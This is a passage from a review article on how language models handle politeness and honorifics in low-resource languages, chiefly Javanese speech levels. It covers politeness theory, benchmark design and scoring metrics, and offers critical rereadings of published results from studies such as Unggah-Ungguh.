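# Politeness and Honorifics in Low-Resource Languages: How Well Language Models Handle Them

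## How languages mark respect, and how models are tested on it

Linguistic politeness covers how speakers use words to show regard for the people they talk to and about. Most of it is optional in English, but many other languages make part of it compulsory because their grammar has no neutral form. Bengali has three words for "you", and a speaker who wants to say "your" must pick one of them. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic in Dhaka asks an elderly patient *Tor nam ki?*, "What is your name?" The sentence is grammatical and the patient understands it, but *tor* belongs to *tui*, the "you" for close friends, siblings and children, and is insulting when a stranger uses it to an elderly person. Changing that one word, to ask *Apnar nam ki?*, would have made the question acceptable.

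Linguists call an utterance a pragmatic failure when it is grammatical but listeners misunderstand or resent it because it does not fit the social situation. A language model can write fluently and still make this mistake. Over-politeness, choosing a more respectful form than the relationship calls for, can also be a pragmatic failure. An older sister who suddenly calls her little brother *apni*, for example, is likely to sound cold or sarcastic. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models with *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, a test of Bengali social usage, and found that the models often addressed people too formally.

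In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas divided such failures by their cause. A pragmalinguistic failure happens when the speaker misunderstands what a form conveys to native speakers. The receptionist may have learned Bengali from children's cartoons, for example, and think *tor* is the ordinary word. A sociopragmatic failure happens when the speaker knows what each form conveys but misjudges the relationship, say by assuming that staff rank above patients. Both failures can produce the same sentence, so neither the patient nor someone scoring a model's answers can tell the cause from that sentence alone.

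Some test designs can separate the causes of an error. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a KAIST and BMW study of Korean-speaking car assistants, fixed in advance how formal the assistant should be and checked whether it kept to that level. The model had no relationship to judge, so misjudging one could not explain an error. The Bengali test describes a scene and leaves the model to infer who outranks whom, so a wrong answer could have either cause.

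### Pronouns, honorifics and indirectness

Respectful pronouns are the easiest device to count. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* surveys 207 languages and finds no politeness distinction in the pronouns of 136. Another 49 have a two-way split like French *tu* and *vous*, 15 have three or more grades, and in 7, mostly in East and Southeast Asia, polite speakers avoid "you" and use titles or kinship terms instead. Most African languages in the survey lack the distinction, but Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Yoruba* reports that Yoruba speakers address a single elder or superior with a plural pronoun.

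A learner needs to know more than the forms, because similar systems follow different rules. A new son-in-law in France keeps calling his wife's mother *vous*, while one in Germany uses the familiar *du*. Two Russians who use the familiar pronoun can return to the polite one for effect, but two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back. Helmbrecht draws on an old but still useful account by Roger Brown and Albert Gilman, which explains most of the variation by power (differences of rank, which produce one-sided usage) and solidarity (closeness, which produces mutual usage).

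Honorifics are words or word forms that show respect to the person addressed or the person spoken about. Some are verb endings, as in Korean, and others are whole replacement words. In Japanese, for example, the honorific verb *irassharu* can replace the ordinary verb *iku*, "go". *Honorifics in Yaeyaman and Japanese* gives a pair of sentences about a Mr or Ms Suzuki going to the sea that differ only in this verb, and the change only adds respect for Suzuki. Many such choices used together form a register, a variety of a language tied to a kind of situation or relationship. Javanese has a fixed set of registers, called speech levels, ordered by respect, and changing level means changing much of the vocabulary.

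Indirectness means conveying a request, refusal or judgement without stating it outright. An English speaker does this by calling a friend's poem "not terrible", and an Iranian host does it by offering something the guest is supposed to decline, as part of the ritual courtesy called *taarof*. Indirectness is much harder to test than the other two devices because there is no list of polite forms to check an answer against. A Japanese test in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes questions about how to refuse, where some of the wrong options are grammatically correct but too direct to be considerate.

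Many languages distinguish respect for the hearer from respect for the person the sentence is about, whom linguists call the referent. Japanese speakers use the verb *irassharu* to honour the referent and the ending *-masu* to be polite to the hearer. The two choices are independent, so a student gossiping with a classmate about a professor may use an honorific verb with a casual ending, and the same student telling the professor about the classmate may use a plain verb with a polite ending. The distinction disappears with "you", where the hearer is also the referent, but it matters with "he" and "she". A model can be polite to its user throughout and still describe a third person in a form that belittles them.

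### Face, and the objection from Japanese

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson offered the best-known explanation of why people bother with any of this, in a 1987 book that claimed to hold for all languages. They begin from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Negative face is the wish for freedom from imposition, and positive face is the wish for approval. Asking, ordering, offering and even thanking can put one or the other at risk, and Brown and Levinson call these face-threatening acts. A rational speaker estimates the threat and chooses a strategy to match, from bluntness through various kinds of softening to saying nothing at all. They write the estimate as a sum:

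W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between speaker and hearer, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R the size of the imposition as the culture ranks it. Asking a stranger the time has a high D and a very low R. Asking one's employer for a loan has a high P and a high R, so the speaker hedges. Respectful pronouns also soften the threat. Helmbrecht suggests that French *vous* became polite because a plural avoids referring directly to the hearer.

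Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Brown and Levinson's theory, in which politeness softens threats, does not describe Japanese. One of her examples, as Pizziconi relates it in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, is the sentence "Today is Saturday". A Japanese speaker must end it with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. The sentence threatens nobody, so the theory does not explain the choice. The linguist Sachiko Ide generalized the point by distinguishing volition, the strategic politeness that Brown and Levinson describe, from discernment (*wakimae*), which is conformity to what rank and setting prescribe. On her account, discernment dominates in Japanese and volition in American English.

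Pizziconi thinks the critics overreached. Matsumoto had called the wish to preserve one's own territory "alien to Japanese", yet Japanese speakers soften blunt judgements by turning them into negative questions, much as an English speaker says "I don't think John's plan is good". Ide and her colleagues wrote in 1986 that people obey discernment because violations offend others and hurt the speaker's own social image, which is hard to tell apart from losing face. Pizziconi concedes that Brown and Levinson gave too much weight to calculation and too little to fixed norms. This middle position seems right, because the Saturday sentence shows that some marking is obligatory but not that Japanese speakers lack the concerns Brown and Levinson's theory describes.

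The dispute affects how models can be tested. Scoring is nearly mechanical when marking is obligatory, because native speakers can say in advance which forms are acceptable. It is harder when politeness is a strategy, since many different wordings might be acceptable. Even an obligatory choice can have more than one right answer, though. Sijan and colleagues let their annotators name a second acceptable pronoun for a scene and counted either one as correct.

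### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text and few datasets for training and testing models, regardless of how many people speak it. Igbo, for example, has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria but is still low-resource. *Kakugo* (2026), a project that trains small models for such languages, puts Javanese in the same class as Galician, although Javanese has tens of millions of speakers and Galician has two or three million.

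Definitions of "low-resource" vary. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (2026) applies the term to Bengali, which has 300 million speakers. That is fair in comparison with English, but Bengali, Hindi and Persian plainly have more text and more tests than Javanese, Yoruba or Cebuano, so a result in Bengali does not show how well models handle a language with scarce data.

Results for Bengali, Hindi and Persian are still informative because these languages use the same devices as lower-resource languages and researchers have examined them in more detail. The Bengali test alone has 1,719 items, which native speakers wrote and checked. The results can also help predict failures. If a model mishandles respect in a language where it has seen a lot of text, it will probably do no better in one where it has seen little, though success in Bengali doesn't justify predicting success in Javanese.

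How much a shortage of text hurts performance depends heavily on the model. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions about Igbo customs in English and in Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% correct in English to 46.1% in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 1.1 percentage points. When the models answered in their own words, most showed poor cultural knowledge in English and did little worse in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly reduced the quality of the language and its pragmatic fit. A shortage of text may therefore hurt politeness more than factual knowledge, though this evidence covers one language and eight models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

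### Four kinds of test

In a classification task, the model receives a sentence and returns a label, such as its speech level. Such tasks are easy to run and score. They test whether the model recognises the forms, but not whether it would select the right one for a given person or could produce it.

A multiple-choice question can specify the social situation. In the Japanese test above, a junior employee speaks to a client's senior manager, and the model picks a verb form from options that differ only in register. The quality of such a test depends on its wrong answers. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a study of idioms and proverbs, points out that a model can often rule out an implausible option without understanding anything. To address this, some of the study's wrong explanations change only one element of the correct one.

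Random guessing also earns points, and the expected score depends on the test's design. It is 25% when each question has four options and one right answer, but 42.2% on the Bengali pronoun items, because some scenes have two acceptable answers. A model that scores 45% on those items is therefore barely better than chance.

The Igbo study provides the clearest evidence that multiple-choice scores can mislead. Every question had a multiple-choice version and an open one. Two models scored 99% or better on the English multiple-choice version, but when native speakers graded open answers to a fifth of the questions, they found that most models fell far short on cultural knowledge, in English as well as Igbo. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models had been matching patterns in the options. Scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to culture. GPT-OSS 20B returned an empty answer to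 11,826 of 19,536 multiple-choice prompts because its hidden reasoning used up the permitted length, and the researchers had to mark all of those as errors.

In translation tasks, a model translates a sentence into another language or another speech level of the same language. These tasks test production and can be scored quickly against a reference translation. But English usually doesn't mark the relationship between speaker and listener. The right Javanese translation of "Have you eaten?" depends on who is asking whom, which the English sentence doesn't specify. Jeong and colleagues left their honorific examples out of an English table because the distinctions disappear in translation. The same problem can affect any test first written in English. *Kakugo* used GPT-5 to translate 80 English prompts into Galician, Javanese and Yoruba. Native speakers then corrected the unnatural ones, but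 their corrections do not supply a social setting missing from the originals.

Free generation, in which the model writes its own response to a situation, comes closest to real use. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used the same English scenarios, such as giving feedback on a friend's piano playing, in both a fixed-choice test and a free-response test. When choosing among eight fixed phrases, the larger models behaved much like people, who tended to say "wasn't terrible" about a bad performance. GPT-4o's choices correlated with human ones at 0.75. When people and models answered freely, they rarely used such phrases. Of 1,248 responses, 527 used "was" or "wasn't" plus an adjective, and only 35 of those softened a judgement with a negation.

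The free answers also showed that the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) relied on hedging and distance even where people would have offered warmth, a difference that could not have shown up in the eight phrases. Human evaluators still preferred the models' answers in 66% of comparisons, so being preferred does not establish that a model is polite in the way people are.

When a test uses free generation, somebody has to read the answers. Many researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, but these judges have a poor record on respect marking in less common languages. When Jeong and colleagues compared model judges with Korean annotators, agreement on honorifics was 0.69, largely because the judges confused two neighbouring levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding a simple check of the verb endings raised it to 0.94. The check works because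 Korean marks this kind of respect with a suffix, so it would not help in judging a refusal in taarof.

Model judges seem to fail on more criteria when a language has less text. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5. The speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the model judges' averages stayed between 1.89 and 2.89. On quality of language, the judges rated a small GPT-2 model slightly above a much larger Russian one, but the speakers rated the Russian model higher, by 3.82 to 2.33. In the Igbo study, the model judges agreed with people about linguistic quality but failed on cultural accuracy. Perhaps the judges are better at Igbo than at Bashkir, but they could not replace native speakers in either language.

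Scores in any test format need a native-speaker baseline, which is the score native speakers get on the same test. If native speakers agree with the answer key only 85% of the time, a model that scores 85% already does as well as they do. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning, had ten English and ten Mandarin speakers answer all 60 items in one of its sets. It also used three wordings of each type of prompt, since phrasing can shift a model's score. The models it tested include DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash, both from 2026, but it covers only English and Mandarin, which are high-resource languages.

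### Reading the scores

One invented example can illustrate all the usual measures. A model reads 100 Bengali sentences that each address somebody and has to identify the 20 that native speakers judged rude.

| | Speakers: rude | Speakers: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Model: rude | 10 | 5 |
| Model: fine | 10 | 75 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 10 plus 75 out of 100, or 85%. A model that never called anything rude would get 80%. Precision is the share of the sentences the model called rude that really were rude, 10 out of 15, or 67%. Recall is the share of the rude sentences that the model caught, 10 out of 20, or 50%. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that falls closer to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or about 0.57. When a task has several classes, such as four speech levels, researchers often compute F1 for each level and take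 the mean, so that good results on a common level don't obscure poor results on a rare one.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Treat the model in the table as a second annotator. The two agree on 85 sentences. But one says "rude" 20% of the time and the other 15%, so even if both labelled at random they would agree on 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71 of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

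κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators of the Bengali test reached 0.82, which is high for judgements about politeness. A low kappa among native speakers usually means that the question has no single correct answer, in which case a model's accuracy on it means little.

### Preference tuning

After its first training, a model only continues text. Developers then show it examples of good answers. In preference tuning, which comes next, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Raters tend to reward courtesy and caution as well as usefulness, so preference tuning may be the reason when a model is too polite. Zhao and Hawkins found that their models sometimes kept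 softening bad news when the task was simply to inform. They suggest that training to be "helpful and harmless" may be the reason, but their figures support this only weakly. They tested two large models before and after this later training, and compared each version's responses with no stated goal to its responses when the goal was to be kind. If tuning made models gentler by default, the two sets of responses should have become more alike. Instead, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.53 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.73 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 72B.

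## Javanese: choosing among four speech levels

Javanese has about 98 million speakers, who choose among four speech levels: ngoko, ngoko alus, krama and krama alus (*alus* means "refined"). Treating the levels as two separate choices, one about the hearer and one about the person the sentence mentions, is more helpful than ranking them from casual to highly respectful, as most descriptions do.

*Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sentence at all four levels. In it, a woman called Srini ate *pecel* (vegetables in peanut sauce) off a *pincuk* (a plate folded from a banana leaf). *Mbak*, literally "older sister", is an everyday title for a young woman.

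In ngoko the sentence is *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk*, and in krama alus it is *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk*. Only the verb "eat" and the word for "her plate" change across the four levels. The ending of "her plate" depends on the listener. It is *-e* with a friend (ngoko and ngoko alus) and *-ipun* with a stranger or a superior (krama and krama alus). The noun before the ending depends on whether the speaker honours Srini, whoever is listening. It is *ajang* in ngoko and krama, and the honorific *ambeng* in the two alus levels. The verb depends on both the listener and Srini. A speaker who honours Srini says *dhahar* to anybody, while one who does not says *mangan* to a friend and *nedha* to a stranger.

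| | No special respect for Srini | Respect for Srini |
|---|---|---|
| Casual with the hearer | ngoko: *mangan*, *ajange* | ngoko alus: *dhahar*, *ambenge* |
| Polite to the hearer | krama: *nedha*, *ajangipun* | krama alus: *dhahar*, *ambengipun* |

Ngoko alus looks like a mixture because the speaker uses casual grammar to address the hearer and a few honorific words to show respect for someone else. A speaker might use it to ask a friend what the friend's father ate today. Japanese speakers make the same two choices with *-masu* and *irassharu*.

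Speakers can also use ngoko alus when the person they mention is the hearer. "Bring that orange!" is *Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi!* in ngoko alus, with honorific words for "you" and "bring" but casual words for "that orange". In krama alus, "that orange" also changes, to *jeram menika*. Ngoko alus suits a hearer who is both close to the speaker and senior, such as an older sister.

Switching speech level can change most of the words in a sentence. "Bu Haiti is going to buy twenty-five kilos of sugar" is *Bu Haiti arep tuku gula selawe kilo* in ngoko and *Bu Haiti badhe tumbas gendhis selangkung kilo* in krama. Every word except her name and *kilo* changes, even the number. The sentence continues with "I have already sold it", where the alus levels use *adalem*, a humble word for "I". These levels can therefore lower the speaker as well as raise others.

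### Where the test sentences come from

Farhansyah and colleagues built a benchmark called Unggah-Ungguh, after the Javanese term for speech etiquette. It has 4,024 sentences: 1,419 in ngoko, 590 in ngoko alus, 1,414 in krama and 601 in krama alus. Most are example sentences from a printed dictionary of the speech levels, and the rest come from textbooks. The team scanned the pages, and a native speaker corrected the scanning errors using the printed text. Another native speaker then reviewed every sentence and fixed 58 more mistakes.

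Most of the labels come from the dictionary. The paper does not report how often native speakers would assign the same labels, so the scores below have no native-speaker baseline.

The researchers tested seven models, all from around 2024, and ran each task once. The two large models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other five, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Sailor2 (built for Southeast Asian languages) and two versions of SahabatAI (adapted to Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese).

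### Naming the level of a sentence

In the classification task, each model read a sentence and returned a number for its speech level. GPT-4o did best, with 53.5% correct, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50.7%. Always answering "ngoko" would have scored 35.3%, more than Sailor2 (33.6%) or Gemma 2 (28.4%).

A simple program did far better. It looks up each word in a list that gives the word's level, picks the level with the most words, then moves the answer up a step if the sentence contains an honorific and down a step if it contains a ngoko word. Farhansyah and colleagues report 88.4% for this rule. (As printed, the last step would send a typical ngoko alus sentence back down to ngoko, so the program they ran probably differs a little from the published one.)

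They also fine-tuned several small models, training them further on four fifths of the labelled sentences and testing them on the rest. The best, Javanese DistilBERT, reached 95.7% accuracy. That score might have been inflated, because the training set could have contained the same sentence at another level. But accuracy was still 93.1% when the researchers put all versions of a sentence in either the training set or the test set.

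A word list can identify the speech levels successfully, so the words in the sentences provide the information needed. Ambiguity therefore doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's low score. But the prompt named the four levels without explaining them and asked for only a number. GPT-4o may know more Javanese than it can label, just as many people speak a language well without being able to name its grammatical categories.

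GPT-4o found 91.1% of the ngoko sentences but labeled none of the 590 ngoko alus sentences correctly, so its F1 on that level is 0. It labeled 44% of them krama alus, 31% ngoko and 24% krama. In the grid above, the krama alus labels are right about the person mentioned but wrong about the hearer, the ngoko labels are right only about the hearer, and the krama labels are wrong about both. The most common mistake, krama alus, is what one would expect from a reader who recognizes *dhahar* as very respectful but overlooks the casual *-e* two words later.

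Farhansyah and colleagues read the results differently. They see a strong bias towards ngoko and attribute it to the amount of ngoko in the Javanese text that models train on. Their evidence includes Gemini's 90.1% precision on ngoko, but high precision points the other way, since a model that overused the label would often be wrong when it gave it. The published figures allow a direct check. The number of times a model used a label is its recall times the true number of sentences, divided by its precision. For GPT-4o and krama alus, that is

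0.824 × 601 / 0.299 ≈ 1,656

GPT-4o gave the most respectful label, krama alus, to about 1,656 sentences when only 601 were krama alus. These must have included more than half of the plain krama sentences. Both large models, GPT-4o and Gemini, tend to label anything polite as krama alus. GPT-4o overused ngoko only slightly, and Gemini underused it. Some of the smaller models do favour ngoko, above all Sailor2, which applied it to nearly nine sentences in ten. Gemma 2 labelled about two thirds of all sentences krama.

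Amin, Yuliawati and Alfina (2025), in *Classification of Honorific Levels in Javanese*, avoided this difficulty by using only two levels, ngoko and krama, as does *LoraxBench* (2025), a test suite for Indonesian languages. They compared a hand-written rule, several older machine-learning methods and BERT, a small language model, on 979 sentences that they had annotated themselves. BERT scored highest, with an F1 of 95.3%. The data contain about ten krama sentences for every ngoko one, so the result depends on fewer than 90 ngoko sentences. It agrees with the Unggah-Ungguh result that a small model trained for the purpose can identify politeness to the hearer, but it provides no evidence about ngoko alus.

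### Changing the level, and the copy baseline

In the next task, the model had to convert a sentence from one speech level to another. Farhansyah and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU calculates what share of the answer's words also occur in the reference, along with the shares for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares into a kind of average. Answers shorter than the reference lose points.

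BLEU has a weakness here, because sentences at different levels can share most of their words. Suppose a model has to turn the ngoko alus sentence about Srini into krama alus and returns it unchanged. Five of the six words match the reference, and so do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four:

BLEU = 100 × (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 54

A model that returns its input unchanged can score 54 BLEU. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a copy baseline, the score that the unchanged input would get. A model's BLEU score is evidence of skill at changing levels only if it beats this baseline. The table gives GPT-4o's score for each pair, with the copy baseline in brackets.

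| From | To ngoko | To ngoko alus | To krama | To krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | | 23.7 (30.3) | 22.9 (10.1) | 19.7 (8.2) |
| Ngoko alus | 38.8 (30.0) | | 16.8 (8.7) | 35.0 (28.1) |
| Krama | 36.8 (10.0) | 17.7 (8.7) | | 32.6 (31.5) |
| Krama alus | 29.9 (8.2) | 24.3 (28.1) | 25.6 (31.4) | |

GPT-4o scores below the baseline on three of the twelve pairs: ngoko to ngoko alus, krama alus to ngoko alus, and krama alus to krama. It also scores below the baseline on these three pairs under chrF++, a metric that also compares sequences of characters. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o beats the baseline on every pair, but the figures printed there contradict this.

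The large gains over copying are convincing. GPT-4o scores 36.8 from krama to ngoko, where copying scores 10.0, so it must have learned many of the word pairs. Its lead of 1.1 points from krama to krama alus is much weaker evidence. A score below the copying baseline does not prove that the model made a sentence less appropriate, since it may have changed the right ending but lost points for replacing a noun with an acceptable synonym.

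Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that models struggle with levels that are close together. This fits the three failures but can't fully explain them, because the distance between two levels is the same in both directions. GPT-4o beats the baseline by almost nine points when converting ngoko alus down to ngoko, but falls more than six points short of it when converting ngoko up to ngoko alus. It seems better at removing honorifics from casual speech than at adding them. It also scores lower when the target is ngoko alus or krama, the two levels it had trouble recognising, than when the target is ngoko or krama alus. Its average for the two weaker targets is about 22.

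In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o only partly converted a casual remark into krama alus. The input was *Rambutmu ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo apa?*, "Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?" The reference changes the words for "hair", "your", "smell", "use" and "what", but GPT-4o changed only "your" and "what". Its version therefore has the most respectful word for "you" in a mostly casual sentence. For "what", it wrote *punapa* where the reference has *menapa*. These are two forms of the same polite word, but BLEU counts the difference as an error.

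Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the baseline on only four pairs. It scored 0.8 from krama to krama alus, where copying would have scored 31.5. A score that low suggests a fault in the output or in how the researchers extracted it, more than ignorance of Javanese, and a second run might have shown whether that was the cause. The five small models scored no higher than 1.3 on any pair. Llama 3.1 often answered in Indonesian. One SahabatAI model changed a sentence in which the people ask Raden Wijaya to become king of Majapahit into one in which the warriors want Jayanagara, Wijaya's son.

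### Translating to and from Indonesian

Indonesian has no speech levels of this kind, so an Indonesian sentence does not show which Javanese level to use. Farhansyah and colleagues named the target level in the prompt to address this, so the errors here are pragmalinguistic, as in the Korean car test.

GPT-4o was better at translating from Javanese than into it. It scored between 27.5 and 38.3 BLEU when translating into Indonesian, depending on the speech level of the Javanese. When translating from Indonesian, it scored 27.8 for ngoko but only 14 to 16 for each of the other three levels.

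Specialised translation systems can learn krama from fairly little data. Yuliawati, Alfina and Budi (2025), in *From Corpus to Benchmark*, collected 1,000 pairs of Indonesian and krama sentences and used them to fine-tune three models previously trained on Javanese that was mostly or entirely ngoko. NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, did best in both directions. The researchers conclude that a small, good-quality corpus is enough.

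Prayoga, Ermawan and colleagues (2026) seem to have run the only test of a newer general-purpose model on these sentences, reported in *Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels*. They took 500 Unggah-Ungguh sentences for each of three levels, leaving out ngoko alus, and pasted the Indonesian versions into Google's Gemini chat interface in batches. They do not identify the version, though they had used Gemini 2.5 Flash in preliminary trials. Their results are much higher than those from 2025.

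| BLEU from Indonesian | Ngoko | Krama | Krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Farhansyah and colleagues) | 16.8 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o (Farhansyah and colleagues) | 27.8 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Newer Gemini (Prayoga and colleagues) | 43.0 | 24.9 | 42.8 |

The comparison is rough because the newer test used only some of the sentences, and its prompt explained that krama alus is for a highly respected hearer or subject, which the 2025 prompt did not. The benchmark had also been public since 2025, so the newer Gemini may have been trained on some of the answers. But memorised answers should have helped krama as much as krama alus, and krama stayed far behind, so some of the improvement is probably real. Krama is still the weak level, as it was for GPT-4o. A model that adds honorifics to any polite sentence would produce this pattern, but Prayoga and colleagues had no native speakers look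 at the output, so nobody has confirmed this explanation.

They also fine-tuned two translation models, but those results are unreliable. They report training on 3,434 sentence pairs and testing on a separate 1,500. But the benchmark has only 4,024 sentences, of which exactly 3,434 are ngoko, krama or krama alus. The test pairs must have come from the same pool, so the fine-tuned M2M100 model's score of 32.3 is probably due largely to memorization. NLLB-200's scores before and after fine-tuning are identical to six decimal places, which suggests that they tested the original model twice. That would also explain why they found no benefit from fine-tuning when Yuliawati and colleagues did. Neither problem affects the Gemini figures, because Gemini was not fine-tuned.

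Without fine-tuning, NLLB-200 scored 13.5 on ngoko and about 3 on both krama levels. It was not told which level to use, and its single setting for Javanese in practice means ngoko. Given a sentence asking whether a red item is a shirt or a napkin, it produced *abang kuwi klambi*, all ngoko words, although the reference was in krama. Someone using such a system to write to a future father-in-law would, without any warning, address him as they would a schoolfriend.

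### Choosing a level in conversation

In the conversation task, the model has to infer the speech levels from a scenario. Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles and a short context in English that states who has the higher status. The model writes one line for each speaker. When a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses, for example, the grandchild should use krama alus and the grandmother ngoko.

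Gemini 1.5 Pro handled a similar scene well. A grandfather gives his grandchild pocket money and says in ngoko to study hard and not just play. The grandchild replies in krama, *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandfather. I will study hard"). In one of the worse attempts, Gemma 2 had one stranger ask another for directions using *ora mboten*, which repeats "not", first in ngoko and then in krama.

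The researchers ran the task with and without a hint that explained when to use each level. Javanese DistilBERT, the best classifier from the first task, then labeled the level of every line. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, gives the score for using ngoko every time, calculated from the number of scenarios that call for each level.

| Correct level, % | A, no hint | A, hint | B, no hint | B, hint |
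|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Sailor2 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| SahabatAI (Llama 3) | 41.9 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| SahabatAI (Gemma 2) | 41.3 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Always ngoko | 43.1 | 43.1 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

Every model in the table scores higher as speaker B than as speaker A, although Farhansyah and colleagues write that the models consistently did better as A, and infer that opening a conversation at the right level is easier than replying. B's scores are higher because ngoko is the right answer for 97 of B's 160 lines but only 69 of A's, which favors models that mostly write ngoko.

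Their claim is based on separate scores for each level, and B scores higher only on ngoko. But just 8 of A's lines and 15 of B's call for krama, and 9 and 11 call for ngoko alus, so one lucky answer can change recall for those levels by seven points or more. Krama alus has more cases, 74 for A and 37 for B, but A's and B's lines differ in situation as well as speaking order. The data do not show whether opening or replying is harder.

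More seriously, the last row shows that no model did better as speaker B than it would have by always using ngoko. As speaker A, only Sailor2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat that strategy, by nine scenarios and five, and Gemini lost its lead when given the hint. With one run per model, differences of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also report that the models wrote mostly ngoko, so the bias towards ngoko that was doubtful in GPT-4o's classifications does appear in the dialogue it writes. GPT-4o overrates the politeness of sentences it reads and tends to write too casually. In Bengali, by contrast, models were often too formal.

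The hint made little difference. It lowered the score for speaker A in five of the seven models and left the score for speaker B unchanged in four. Only Llama 3.1 clearly improved, by five points as speaker B, and that merely brought it close to the always-ngoko score. The hint's wording may partly explain this. It recommends krama for equals or superiors who are not close, and krama alus for superiors or unfamiliar equals, so two strangers of the same rank fit both descriptions.

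### What the scores leave out

Scoring the conversations is also a problem. DistilBERT was trained on dictionary sentences, and its 95.7% accuracy applies to sentences of that kind, but the models' conversations were often partly in Indonesian. In Gemma 2's scene about directions, the second stranger answers *Maaf Pak, aku kurang tau kok. Aku baru di sini*, which is informal Indonesian for "Sorry, sir, I don't really know. I'm new here". The classifier has no label for "not Javanese", so it must assign this reply one of the four Javanese levels. If it chose ngoko in a scenario that called for ngoko, the reply would be scored as correct even though it is in Indonesian.

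A single label per line also doesn't show whom the speaker is honoring. Javanese speakers do not use honorific words about themselves, so *Kula badhe dhahar* ("I am about to eat"), with the honorific verb *dhahar*, is a well-known kind of mistake. The polite version uses *nedha*. A classifier that looks for krama endings and honorific words could easily label the mistake krama alus and count it as correct. Jeong and colleagues checked their Korean scoring against human annotators, but Farhansyah and colleagues report no such check on the conversations.

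Some scenarios may also have more than one right level. Farhansyah and colleagues say in introducing the task that a student should address a teacher in krama alus, but in one of their scenarios a student tells a teacher what he ate that day, and the expected level is krama. Krama is defensible here, since he is talking about himself and has nobody to honour. But he could also call himself *adalem*, the humble "I" that appears in the krama alus sentence about sugar, and the scorer might then mark the answer wrong for being more respectful. The Bengali test avoided some of this problem by accepting a second answer where its annotators had named one.

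Farhansyah and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus has no spoken language or regional dialects. This matters because Javanese speakers also use other languages in conversation. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Jember Javanese Spontaneous Speech Corpus* (2026), about ten hours of recordings from East Java, includes speakers who switch between Javanese, Madurese, Indonesian and English. FISIP UBB's *Preserving Social Harmony* (2026), a university's account of research on multilingual conversation, reports that younger people increasingly prefer Indonesian for its equality but still care about others' face and feelings when speaking it. For these speakers, politeness involves choosing a language as well as a speech level, which no task in Unggah-Ungguh covers.

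Mixing also makes errors harder to define. Farhansyah and colleagues count Indonesian words in the generated conversations as mistakes, including *nasi* ("rice"), which a Javanese speaker might well use in casual chat, and *aku* ("I"), which is also the ordinary ngoko word. Native speakers could sort out such cases by reading the conversations, but nobody appears to have published such a study, or a rerun of the classification, level-change or conversation tasks on a 2026 model.

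## Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese: understanding text in polite registers

Someone who writes to a chatbot in krama may not mind a reply in the wrong speech level if the model understands the question. Most models understand krama slightly less well than ngoko, so people who write in krama can expect slightly worse answers, though the gap nearly disappears with one of the best models tested. The results for Sundanese and Madurese are mixed and cast doubt on the usual explanation for the Javanese gap.

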